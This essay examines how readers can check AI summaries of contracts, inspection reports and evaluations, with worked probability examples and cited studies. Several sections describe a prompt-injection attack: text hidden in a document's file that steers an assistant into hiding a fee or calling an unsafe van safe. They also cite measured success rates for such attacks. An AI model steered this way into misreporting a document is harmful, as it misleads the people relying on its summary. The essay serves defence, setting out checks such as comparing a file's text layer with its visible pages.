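In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. To count as a success, an attack generally had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. Participants could revise an attack after seeing its result, so a 0.5% success rate mostly measures how much work it took to find an attack that worked. Once a supplier has found one, that attack may work far more than 0.5% of the time on the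 same model.

The figures may also overstate the danger. Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation their text would enter, including the user's request, which a supplier normally can't. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models were to such attacks, and say the results don't measure how often real attacks happen. AI companies also update their models, so contract wording that misled a model in March may fail in June.

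### Estimating how many suppliers try

Even a perfect measurement of *s* would leave *t* unknown. Microsoft, Barracuda and the courts have found real attempts to steer AI assistants, but they counted the attempts they discovered in web links, emails and court filings. Those counts don't measure what share of suppliers would try to steer an assistant in a contract.

A count of contracts with hidden text would also need adjusting. Suppose somebody scanned 1,000 contracts, 200 of them with an exit fee, and found text meant to hide the fee in ten. All ten would be among the 200, because a supplier without an exit fee has nothing to hide, so *t* would be 5%, not the 1% found across all the contracts. As with the litigants in the last section, the people with the most reason to change the report are those whose documents it is most important to report accurately.

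Suppliers have long been able to hide a fee in a simpler way, by putting it on page 31 in dull language. This is usually legal, and it works on customers who don't read that far. It works less well on an AI that reads every page, so as more customers rely on AI, suppliers may have more reason to plant text that manipulates it. But planted text stays in the file as evidence. If a supplier has thousands of customers, there is a good chance that one of them will find the text, and the supplier would then lose far more than it gained from a few exit fees.

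The owner can therefore judge roughly whether this supplier's contract is above or below the one-in-30 threshold. A standard contract from a well-known company, which many customers' solicitors have already read, is probably below it, but one from an unknown firm whose salesperson suggests letting an AI summarise it might well be above it.

If the owner is unsure which kind of supplier this is, they can use an average value of *m*. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that *m* is 0.2 and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is 0.02, which gives a 1.7% chance of a fee and an expected loss of £170, so they don't need to read the contract. If they thought the chance of 0.2 was 20%, the average would be 0.04 and the expected loss £215, so they should read it.

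The owner can also check the file for manipulation by copying out its text and comparing it with the visible pages. In the 1,000 contracts with *m* at 0.2, suppliers have hidden 40 fees and the assistant has missed another eight by mistake. If the comparison exposes 36 of the 40, 812 contracts remain whose summaries mention no fee, and only 12 of them (1.5%) have one. The owner could then reasonably sign a contract that passed the check without reading it. If suppliers mostly steered assistants with ordinary visible wording, the comparison would catch far fewer than 36, and the owner should pay the £200.

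## A second model asked about the same document: when is agreement evidence?

Before paying £200 to have the contract read, the café owner might ask a second AI system about it, as many people do when an answer matters.

Suppose someone wants to buy a used van for £9,000, and the seller emails them a 20-page inspection report from a garage. The buyer gives the report to an AI assistant and asks whether the garage found the van safe to drive without repairs. The answer is yes. The buyer then asks another company's assistant about the same file, gets the same answer, and feels much more confident about paying.

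How much safer they should feel depends on how likely the second assistant was to say yes if the first one was wrong.

### Two independent witnesses

If two strangers on opposite sides of a road both say that a white car jumped the lights, the car was probably white. Either could be mistaken, but they have little reason to make the same mistake. This inference relies on *independence*, meaning that, given the truth, an error by one witness doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

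The words "given the truth" matter because good witnesses agree most of the time anyway. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who each get five-sixths of their answers right will reach the same conclusion at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met.

Suppose each assistant errs on 10% of yes-or-no questions about inspection reports. Over 1,000 questions, each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second assistant is also wrong on ten of the first one's 100 errors. They are both right on 810 questions and disagree on 180. Of the 820 answers they agree on, ten are wrong, so agreement cuts the chance of an error from 10% to about 1.2%.

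Now suppose the second assistant errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, though each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. In 1,000 cases, both are wrong in 60 and both are right in 860, so 60 of the 920 answers they agree on are wrong, or 6.5%. A buyer who assumed their errors were independent would estimate less than a fifth of the actual risk.

### What another voice adds

Goldman's guru, whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, is the extreme case. Goldman measures how strongly an opinion supports a claim by comparing how likely the expert is to hold it if the claim is true and if it is false. For one assistant, that is 90% against 10%, a ratio of 9. A second opinion multiplies this by a further ratio:

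P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

If the assistants are independent, this ratio is also 9, and the combined ratio is 81. If they share errors as in the example, the ratio is about 96% to 60%, or 1.6, and the combined ratio is about 14. A guru's follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence.

Even a follower who repeats only 40% of the guru's claims adds no evidence by agreeing, if they are just as likely to repeat the false ones as the true ones. Two people may also be repeating a third person whom the novice has never heard of. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could presume that experts are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same experts.

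David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with a weather forecaster. If several sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe a forecast, that seems to be a reason to believe it too, because they may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at predicting the weather.

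Barnett answers a similar objection from Jennifer Lackey. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after concluding that she is good at logic. His confidence in Beth is evidence that her answer is right, but it would be equally good evidence if he had missed the exam. So his matching answer adds no further evidence.

This reply seems right, and David Coady's exception would rarely help the van buyer anyway, because the second assistant only read the same file and never judged whether the first was reliable.

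Barnett's own test is whether someone who knew one opinion could have predicted the other with certainty. He imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex from its strut, all using the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Once one of them has said "male", the others' answers add no evidence, even if they all discovered the method separately. Similarly, two AI systems can make the same mistakes without copying each other if they learned to read in similar ways.

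### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared 349 models' answers on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers on 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé suited the job description in 1,800 pairings.

They looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the larger one it was 42%, against 13% for random choice. (This 60% is not the 60% in the van example, which is how often the second assistant errs when the first does.)

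Two models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. These features left much of the variation unexplained. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Using models from two different companies therefore doesn't guarantee two independent opinions.

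Choosing a second model from a different company still helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, AI judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, where 0 means independent. If two models each err with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both err is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The van example corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. If the correlation were 0.34, the two assistants would err together 4.1% of the time, and 4.6% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

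Much of that gain disappears if the other company's model is worse. If that model were wrong 20% of the time and the correlation were still 0.34, 7.4% of the answers the two models agreed on would be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found something similar when 15 open models judged whether statements were true. Under one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose slightly.

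Most of these studies test what models know or how they judge, not how they read a document. Shared training may matter less when the document states the answer. But models that answered questions about research papers tended to omit the same things, and Zahraei and colleagues found that models were less faithful to claims they disagreed with. If two assistants have learned that a certain van is reliable, both may play down a report that its brakes are failing.

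### Whether newer models err more alike

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar, which fits what Kim and colleagues found about accuracy. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a colour or a dance. At six large companies, later models tended to give more conventional answers, though Claude models followed this trend and then departed from it. These questions have no right answer, so the result doesn't show that models' errors are converging. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found more agreement among newer models over two years but called the trend only suggestive. There was no rise in agreement among additional models that one company released within a few months.

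*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. The two best performers on its 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini, made almost unrelated errors (correlation 0.12), while the errors of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but didn't measure a trend. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Asking more models doesn't help with problems that all of them get wrong.

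The buyer therefore can't assume that newer assistants are either more or less independent than older ones. Newer assistants may well make fewer mistakes, which would make a second opinion less necessary and less useful. If each assistant errs 2% of the time, but the second errs in 80% of the cases where the first does, then 1.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 2% from asking one.

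### When somebody has tampered with the file

Shared training makes two assistants more likely to make some of the same errors. Text hidden in the file can also mislead both, even if they have nothing else in common, because both read it. A teacher comparing the two assistants' answers in Howard's quiz would have found that they agreed on the hidden sixth problem.

Hudson (2026) objects in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* that arguments from agreement can overlook common causes unrelated to the truth. Hidden text in the document is one such cause. Someone who knew which files contained it could allow for it, but the buyer doesn't know.

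Suppose the assistants' ordinary errors are independent, but 30 sellers in 1,000 hide text in their reports that makes any assistant describe a dangerous van as safe. The assistants then agree on about 825 of the 1,000 reports, and about 40 of those shared answers are wrong. That is an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 1.2% without the hidden text. The risk is higher still for a buyer who is told the van is safe, because every tampered report produces that answer.

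A third assistant would reduce the 4.8% only to 4.2%, and if the buyer asked five and they all agreed, it would rise to 5.0%. The more assistants the buyer asks about an honest report, the more likely one of them is to make a mistake and break the agreement. The 30 tampered reports still get a unanimous answer, so they make up a growing share of the reports on which all the assistants agree.

Real attacks don't work on every model. If the hidden text fooled the second assistant in only 15 of the 30 cases, the two assistants would disagree in the other 15. A seller who had tested the text on both assistants could avoid those disagreements.

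### Comparing the checks

A good check is unlikely to be affected by whatever caused the first error. The buyer has five fairly easy options, and the best one depends on what might have gone wrong.

| Check | Would a misreading recur? | Would text hidden by the seller still work? | Would text hidden by the garage still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same assistant, new conversation | Usually | Usually | Usually |
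| Another company's assistant | Often | Often | Often |
| Same assistant, copy from the garage | Usually | No | Usually |
| Same assistant, pictures of the pages | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| A quick look by the buyer | Rarely | No | No |

Asking the same assistant again mostly catches random errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an exercise in which 53 people put hard questions to models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. A model can therefore repeat itself consistently and still be wrong, though we can't infer much about inspection reports from the 48% figure, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were difficult.

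Asking the opposite question is a better use of the same assistant. In a new conversation, the buyer could ask whether the garage found that the van needs repairs before anyone drives it. If the assistant says yes to both questions, at least one answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used this method to find errors without knowing the right answers. It misses consistent errors, such as wrongly saying both that the van is safe and that it doesn't need those repairs.

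A copy of the report from the garage won't contain anything the seller added, as long as the buyer requests it using contact details that didn't come from the seller. A second copy from the seller would be no check on the seller, and the garage's copy wouldn't help if the garage had planted the text.

Giving the assistant screenshots of the pages instead of the PDF removes text that exists only in the file's text layer. The screenshots may still include very faint or tiny words, or visible wording that steers the assistant. The assistant may also misread them.

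A person who skims the report will miss more than an assistant does, but will probably miss different things. Suppose the buyer's quick look gives the wrong answer 25% of the time, independently of the first assistant. They would agree on 700 of 1,000 reports and be wrong about 25 of those, or 3.6%, compared with 6.5% for a second assistant that errs only 10% of the time but often on the same reports as the first. However, the buyer and the first assistant would disagree on 300 reports, instead of 80 with the second assistant, and each disagreement takes time to resolve.

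Nobody seems to have measured how independent people and AI systems are when they read the same document. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a rough comparison from forecasting, where the errors of three AI models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The buyer should skim the report before rereading the assistant's answer, since someone who expects a safe van may miss the line about the brakes.

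### When the checks disagree

If two equally accurate assistants give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong. The buyer's confidence in the first answer should therefore fall from 90% to about 50%, however confident either assistant sounds.

Asking a third assistant to break the tie is not very informative, because it may share the mistake of one of the other two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and that the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Goldman argues that a smaller group of people can likewise deserve more weight than a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

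When two assistants disagree, it is better to find out what they disagree about. If one says that the garage found worn brake pads and the other says that the garage found no faults, the buyer can search the report for brake pads, and finding worn ones listed there would settle the question.

The kind of check that produced the disagreement suggests its cause. If the same assistant changes its answer in a new conversation, it may have made a mistake, or the report may be ambiguous. If it calls the van safe when it reads the seller's file but not when it reads the garage's copy, the buyer should repeat both tests and then compare the two documents. If they differ on the brakes, the buyer has reason to distrust everything else the seller has sent, including the service history.

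Two assistants that rarely disagree, even over many documents, aren't necessarily accurate. In the van example, every assistant was wrong equally often, but the independent pair disagreed 180 times in 1,000, while the pair that shared errors disagreed only 80 times and was the worse check.

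## Citations beside the summary: what readers trust and what they should check

The van buyer had to ask a second assistant for an answer to compare with the first. Many assistants now include a way to check in the report, by putting a small number or link beside each claim.

Suppose a school governor is deciding whether the school should spend £6,000 on a reading programme. The governor asks an AI assistant to summarise a 60-page evaluation published by the company that sells the programme. The summary makes 20 claims, each with a citation that opens the evaluation at a particular page. One claim, citing page 12, is that pupils gained four months of reading progress. The summary looks thorough, and the governor is inclined to believe it without opening page 12.

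### What citations do to trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults. They used answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with links to sources, and others saw them without. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. The links raised average trust by 0.09 points.

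In some of the answers with links, Li and Aral also changed one link so that it was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

An effect of 0.09 on a seven-point scale is small, so links probably persuade few doubters. The lack of reaction to bad links is more worrying, but some readers may have missed them. Any other links in the answer still worked, so someone who opened only those would have found nothing wrong.

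In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five, so the four extra citations added almost nothing. Some participants got random citations, taken from the answers to other people's questions. After allowing for differences such as age and education, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13.

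These results are less certain than they appear from the published statistics, because the analysis treated 3,040 ratings as independent observations although each person gave about ten of them.

The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see the web address by moving the mouse over a number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, and they tended to trust those answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

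When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as people trusted answers with no citations. But they didn't trust the chatbot's later answers any less, which is odd, because most people would wonder about a colleague's other footnotes if one led to an unrelated page.

Newer studies also suggest that the effect is modest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, maths or medicine, some with information about sources or about the AI's confidence. This information slightly changed people's opinion of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming the sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions.

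The governor may never learn whether the summary was right, so a small first impression could last until the school has paid for the programme.

### How often people open the sources

In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, most respondents said they check answers at least some of the time. When researchers watch what people do, they see less checking.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, had 12 students use nine AI systems and recorded their mouse movements. The students hovered over and clicked references most often in ChatGPT, about 22% and 12% of the time, respectively. Twelve students are too few for exact rates, and the systems date from July 2025. But Ouyang and Narechania had told the students to evaluate the answers' accuracy, so people who only want an answer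 may well click less.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people using the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt no need to check them. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources as the AI.

Checking a report against its source is the right way to find out whether the report is faithful, but the source is weak evidence about whether the reading programme works, because the company wrote the evaluation.

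### Why calibrated trust is not enough

In their 2004 review of research on automation, Lee and See described two opposite failures that calibrated trust should prevent: *misuse*, in which people rely on a machine when they shouldn't, and *disuse*, in which they reject a machine that would have helped.

For reports, we can define calibration precisely. Take all the reports in which a reader has the same confidence, *x*. The reader is calibrated if a share *x* of those reports are faithful, and if this holds for every value of *x*:

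P(faithful | confidence = *x*) = *x*

Even a perfectly calibrated reader may be unable to tell a faithful report from an unfaithful one. The ability to tell them apart is called *discrimination*, and it is close to what Lee and See call resolution. A common measure is the chance that the reader has more confidence in a randomly picked faithful report than in a randomly picked unfaithful one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 50% and perfect discrimination scores 100%.

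Suppose three readers each get 100 reports, of which 80 are faithful.

| Reader | Confidence | Faithful reports | Average confidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all reports alike | 80% in all 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 50% |
| Trusts citations | 90% in the 50 with citations, 70% in the 50 without | 40 of 50 in each group | 80% | 50% |
| Spots most bad reports | 95% in 80, 20% in the other 20 | 76 of 80, and 4 of 20 | 80% | 87.5% |

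All three readers have the right confidence on average. The reader who treats all reports alike is calibrated even by the strict definition, but cannot tell which 20 reports are unfaithful. The reader who trusts citations is overconfident about half the reports and underconfident about the rest. If each reader checked the 20 reports they trusted least, the first two would expect to find four unfaithful ones, while the third would find 16.

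Readers can accept about the right share of an AI's answers and still misjudge individual ones, as one experiment shows. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. The researchers had deliberately created plausible false answers, so on average 30% were wrong. One group of 54 people, who could consult the full article, accepted 71.5% of the answers, close to the 70% that were right.

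However, the group's judgements were correct only 85.7% of the time. These two figures imply that the group accepted about 26% of the wrong answers and rejected about 9% of the right ones. The two mistakes nearly cancelled out in the acceptance rate.

### What raises trust and what tracks accuracy

Readers are much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they have nothing to consult. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people AI answers and explanations for exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the AI's usual explanations, people scored only 59% to 60% on a measure of this ability, little better than guessing. They also overestimated how often the AI was right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the others.

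The models' own probabilities did better. Steyvers and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its answer from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens, and this measure scored 75% to 78% on discrimination. Readers didn't get this information from the explanations.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling the two apart was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the AI gave only its answer and how sure it was, with no evidence of a real difference.

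The models in this study are old, and the researchers picked questions that the models got right only 50% to 63% of the time, so the amount of overconfidence may not be the same for summaries by current systems. But an AI can easily add length whether or not its summary is faithful, so the governor should give length no weight.

Li and Aral also told some participants what percentage of users had found an answer helpful, but the percentages were random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was between 5 and 35 than when it was between 65 and 95, a difference about ten times the effect of a bad link.

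An assistant could help by wording its answers to match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where "I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" matched the probability the model gave its answer. In those ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

But the reader also has to know what the AI is confident about. In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues found that people understood a confidence label in several ways. Some thought it gave the chance that the answer was true, and one thought it meant that the answer matched its source. Another assumed that a very confident AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. If the governor's assistant says it is 95% sure that pupils gained four months, it could be 95% sure that the evaluation reports this gain or that pupils really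 made it.

### When a citation is evidence

The presence of a citation is evidence for a claim only to the extent that correct claims are more likely than incorrect ones to have citations. If the assistant puts a citation after every sentence, right or wrong, the reader can't use the citations to judge which sentences are right until somebody opens them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 85% of the claims in such summaries are faithful, and that the assistant gives a citation for 98% of the faithful claims and 90% of the unfaithful ones. Seeing a citation should raise the governor's confidence in a claim from 85% to 86%. If the governor then checks the cited page, and would find clear support for 95% of the faithful claims but only 10% of the unfaithful ones, finding that support should raise their confidence to about 98%.

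The number of citations can be just as uninformative. Ouyang and Narechania asked each of their nine systems 30 questions, five times each in new conversations. Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which they suspect was a fixed setting, so the number couldn't help a reader judge whether a particular answer was right.

A footnote in a published book is better evidence than a citation in an AI's summary, even for someone who never looks it up. An editor may have checked the footnote, and any reader could expose an author who invents sources. The assistant wrote its summary only for the governor, so if the governor doesn't check page 12, probably nobody will.

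Checking a citation also requires reading the relevant passage, not just opening the link. Two of the nine answers that Li and Aral collected from Google contained mistakes before the researchers changed any links. One gave 19 to 26 as the recommended ages for a tetanus booster every ten years, but the article it cited gave a much wider range. A reader who only glanced at the article would have seen that it was about vaccines and felt reassured. They would have had to find the sentence about age to discover the mistake.

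Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which checking sources did help people judge when to rely on an AI's answer. Some people still relied on wrong answers after checking, so the 10% in the example above matters.

### Spot checks on a summary with 20 claims

If the governor opened all 20 citations, it might take an hour. They may prefer to check five claims picked at random.

Suppose three of the 20 claims are wrong. The chance that the first claim the governor picks is right is 17 in 20. If it is, 16 of the remaining 19 are right, and so on. The chance of missing all three errors is therefore

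17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16 ≈ 0.40

so five checks catch at least one error about 60% of the time. If there is only one wrong claim, because the company planted text to change that claim and the assistant got everything else right, five checks catch it only five times in 20, or 25%.

| Claims checked at random | Chance of catching at least one of three errors | Chance of catching a single planted error |
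|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 25% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 15 | 99% | 75% |

These figures hold only if the governor recognises every error they check. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article caught only about three-quarters of the wrong answers. If the governor did equally well, five checks would catch at least one of the three errors 48% of the time, and the single planted error 19% of the time.

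Five clean checks are therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the summary. If the governor initially thought there was a 10% chance that the summary contained a single planted error, and could recognise the error when checking it, finding nothing wrong in five random claims should lower that chance only to 7.7%.

The governor can do much better by choosing which claims to check. Some of the 20 hardly matter, such as when the company started or how many pages of exercises the programme has. The decision depends on the size of the reading gain, whether the evaluation compared the pupils with similar pupils who didn't use the programme, and how much staff time and money the programme requires. The company would also have most reason to tamper with these claims, because it gains if the summary exaggerates the benefits or understates what the programme requires.

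Suppose five claims fit this description and a planted error would be among them 80% of the time. Checking them would catch the error that often, compared with 25% of the time for five random claims. Even if the governor has misjudged the company's interests and the true figure is 50%, checking the chosen claims would be twice as likely to catch the error as checking random ones.

Choosing the claims this way barely reduces the chance of catching ordinary mistakes. If the assistant is equally likely to make a mistake in any of the 20 claims, the chosen five are as likely to contain one as any other five. When two claims are equally important, the governor should first check the one the assistant is more likely to have got wrong, such as a claim about how far the results apply.

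A random sample is still better for estimating how often the assistant makes mistakes, which someone needs to know to build a track record like the journal editor's. The governor's five claims are too unusual to give that estimate. Even if all five are right, the other 15 may contain mistakes, though these are less likely to change the decision.

If one of the five is wrong, the governor should correct it and then check the other 15 or read the evaluation, because an assistant that made one mistake in five claims may have made several more in the rest. If the mistake favours the company, the governor should also compare the file's text with the displayed pages.

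### Why exact quotations are stronger

The governor can make the checks quicker by asking the assistant to support each important claim with an exact quotation and a page number.

The other two groups in Irons and colleagues' study give some evidence that this helps. One group saw three paragraphs from the article, which ordinary search software had picked because their words best matched the AI's answer. The other saw an AI's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't right.

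People who saw the explanation took about 25 seconds to judge an answer, compared with 33 for those who saw the copied paragraphs and 46 for those who saw the full article. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers. The published averages imply that they accepted about 60% of the wrong ones, compared with about 19% for people who saw the copied paragraphs.

This difference doesn't show in the groups' overall accuracy. People judged correctly 80.8% of the time with the explanation and 83.1% with the paragraphs, a gap that could be due to chance. The totals are close because people with the explanation also accepted nearly all the right answers, while people with the paragraphs rejected about 16% of them. The governor would do some unnecessary reading after rejecting a right claim, but could waste £6,000 after accepting a wrong one.

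The comparison is a little unfair to AI explanations because the researchers had told the AI to justify the answer it was given, although it sometimes pointed out that the answer was wrong. The participants also weren't experts and had no money at stake. Still, the result supports looking at the document's own words before any further explanation from an AI.

Another advantage of an exact quotation is that ordinary software can check it. To check a summary's claim that the programme "clearly outperforms normal lessons", the governor has to read a page or two and decide whether the results justify "clearly" and "normal". If the summary instead quotes the sentence "Pupils gained four months of reading progress", the governor can search for it in a PDF viewer. The software compares characters without interpreting the sentence, so it has no bias towards a more confident version, and text planted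 in the document can't make it report a match that isn't there.

Marchal and colleagues include "robust falsifiability" among the qualities a trustworthy AI agent needs. An exact quotation with a page number comes close to this for a single claim, because if the assistant made the quotation up, one search of the document can show it.

A search normally uses the file's text layer, so if the company had hidden a flattering sentence there, the assistant could quote it exactly and the search would find it. The governor should therefore check that the words are visible where the search highlights them. If the highlighted area looks blank, the file contains hidden text, which is a much bigger problem than a wrong quotation.

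A failed search doesn't prove that the AI invented the sentence either, because a word split across two lines, an unusual quotation mark or a poor scan can prevent a match. Searching for four or five consecutive words from the middle of the sentence usually avoids these problems. If that fails too, the governor can read the cited page.

### What a quotation leaves out

Suppose the search succeeds, and page 12 contains the sentence "Pupils gained four months of reading progress." The sentence before it might explain that this counts only the pupils who finished the programme, and that a third dropped out. Page 41 might report that the gain had disappeared a year later. The governor could then be badly misled by an exact quotation.

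Quotations can also reverse a document's meaning. An evaluation might describe a view to reject it, and if the summary drops the words "Some teachers believed" from the start of a quoted sentence, that view could look like a finding. If the company has steered the assistant, the summary could also mislead with accurate quotations, because the assistant could have picked the most flattering ones.

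Reading the paragraph around a quotation takes a minute and will often reveal a missing qualification nearby, but not one elsewhere in the document. Irons and colleagues found signs of this limit when an answer combined information from several parts of an article. In those cases, people with the full article did better than those with the AI explanation. They also seemed to do better than those with the copied paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

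Spot checks have the same weakness, because the governor picks only from the claims in the summary. Even if they checked all 20 and found every one correct, they wouldn't know whether the assistant had left out the finding that the gain shrank after a year.

To find an omission, the governor has to start from the evaluation. Opening pages at random is inefficient, since five random pages out of 60 would include page 41 only about 8% of the time. It is better to look where bad news usually appears, such as the limitations section, the notes under the main results table, and anything about follow-up tests or pupils who dropped out. The governor can then check whether the summary mentions what they find.

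The governor can also ask the assistant to quote every passage that counts against buying the programme. Each quotation they find on the page is solid evidence, and it is less likely to result from steering, because the company wouldn't want the governor to see it. But if the assistant says there are none, that is only another argument from silence, and the governor should read the limitations section anyway.
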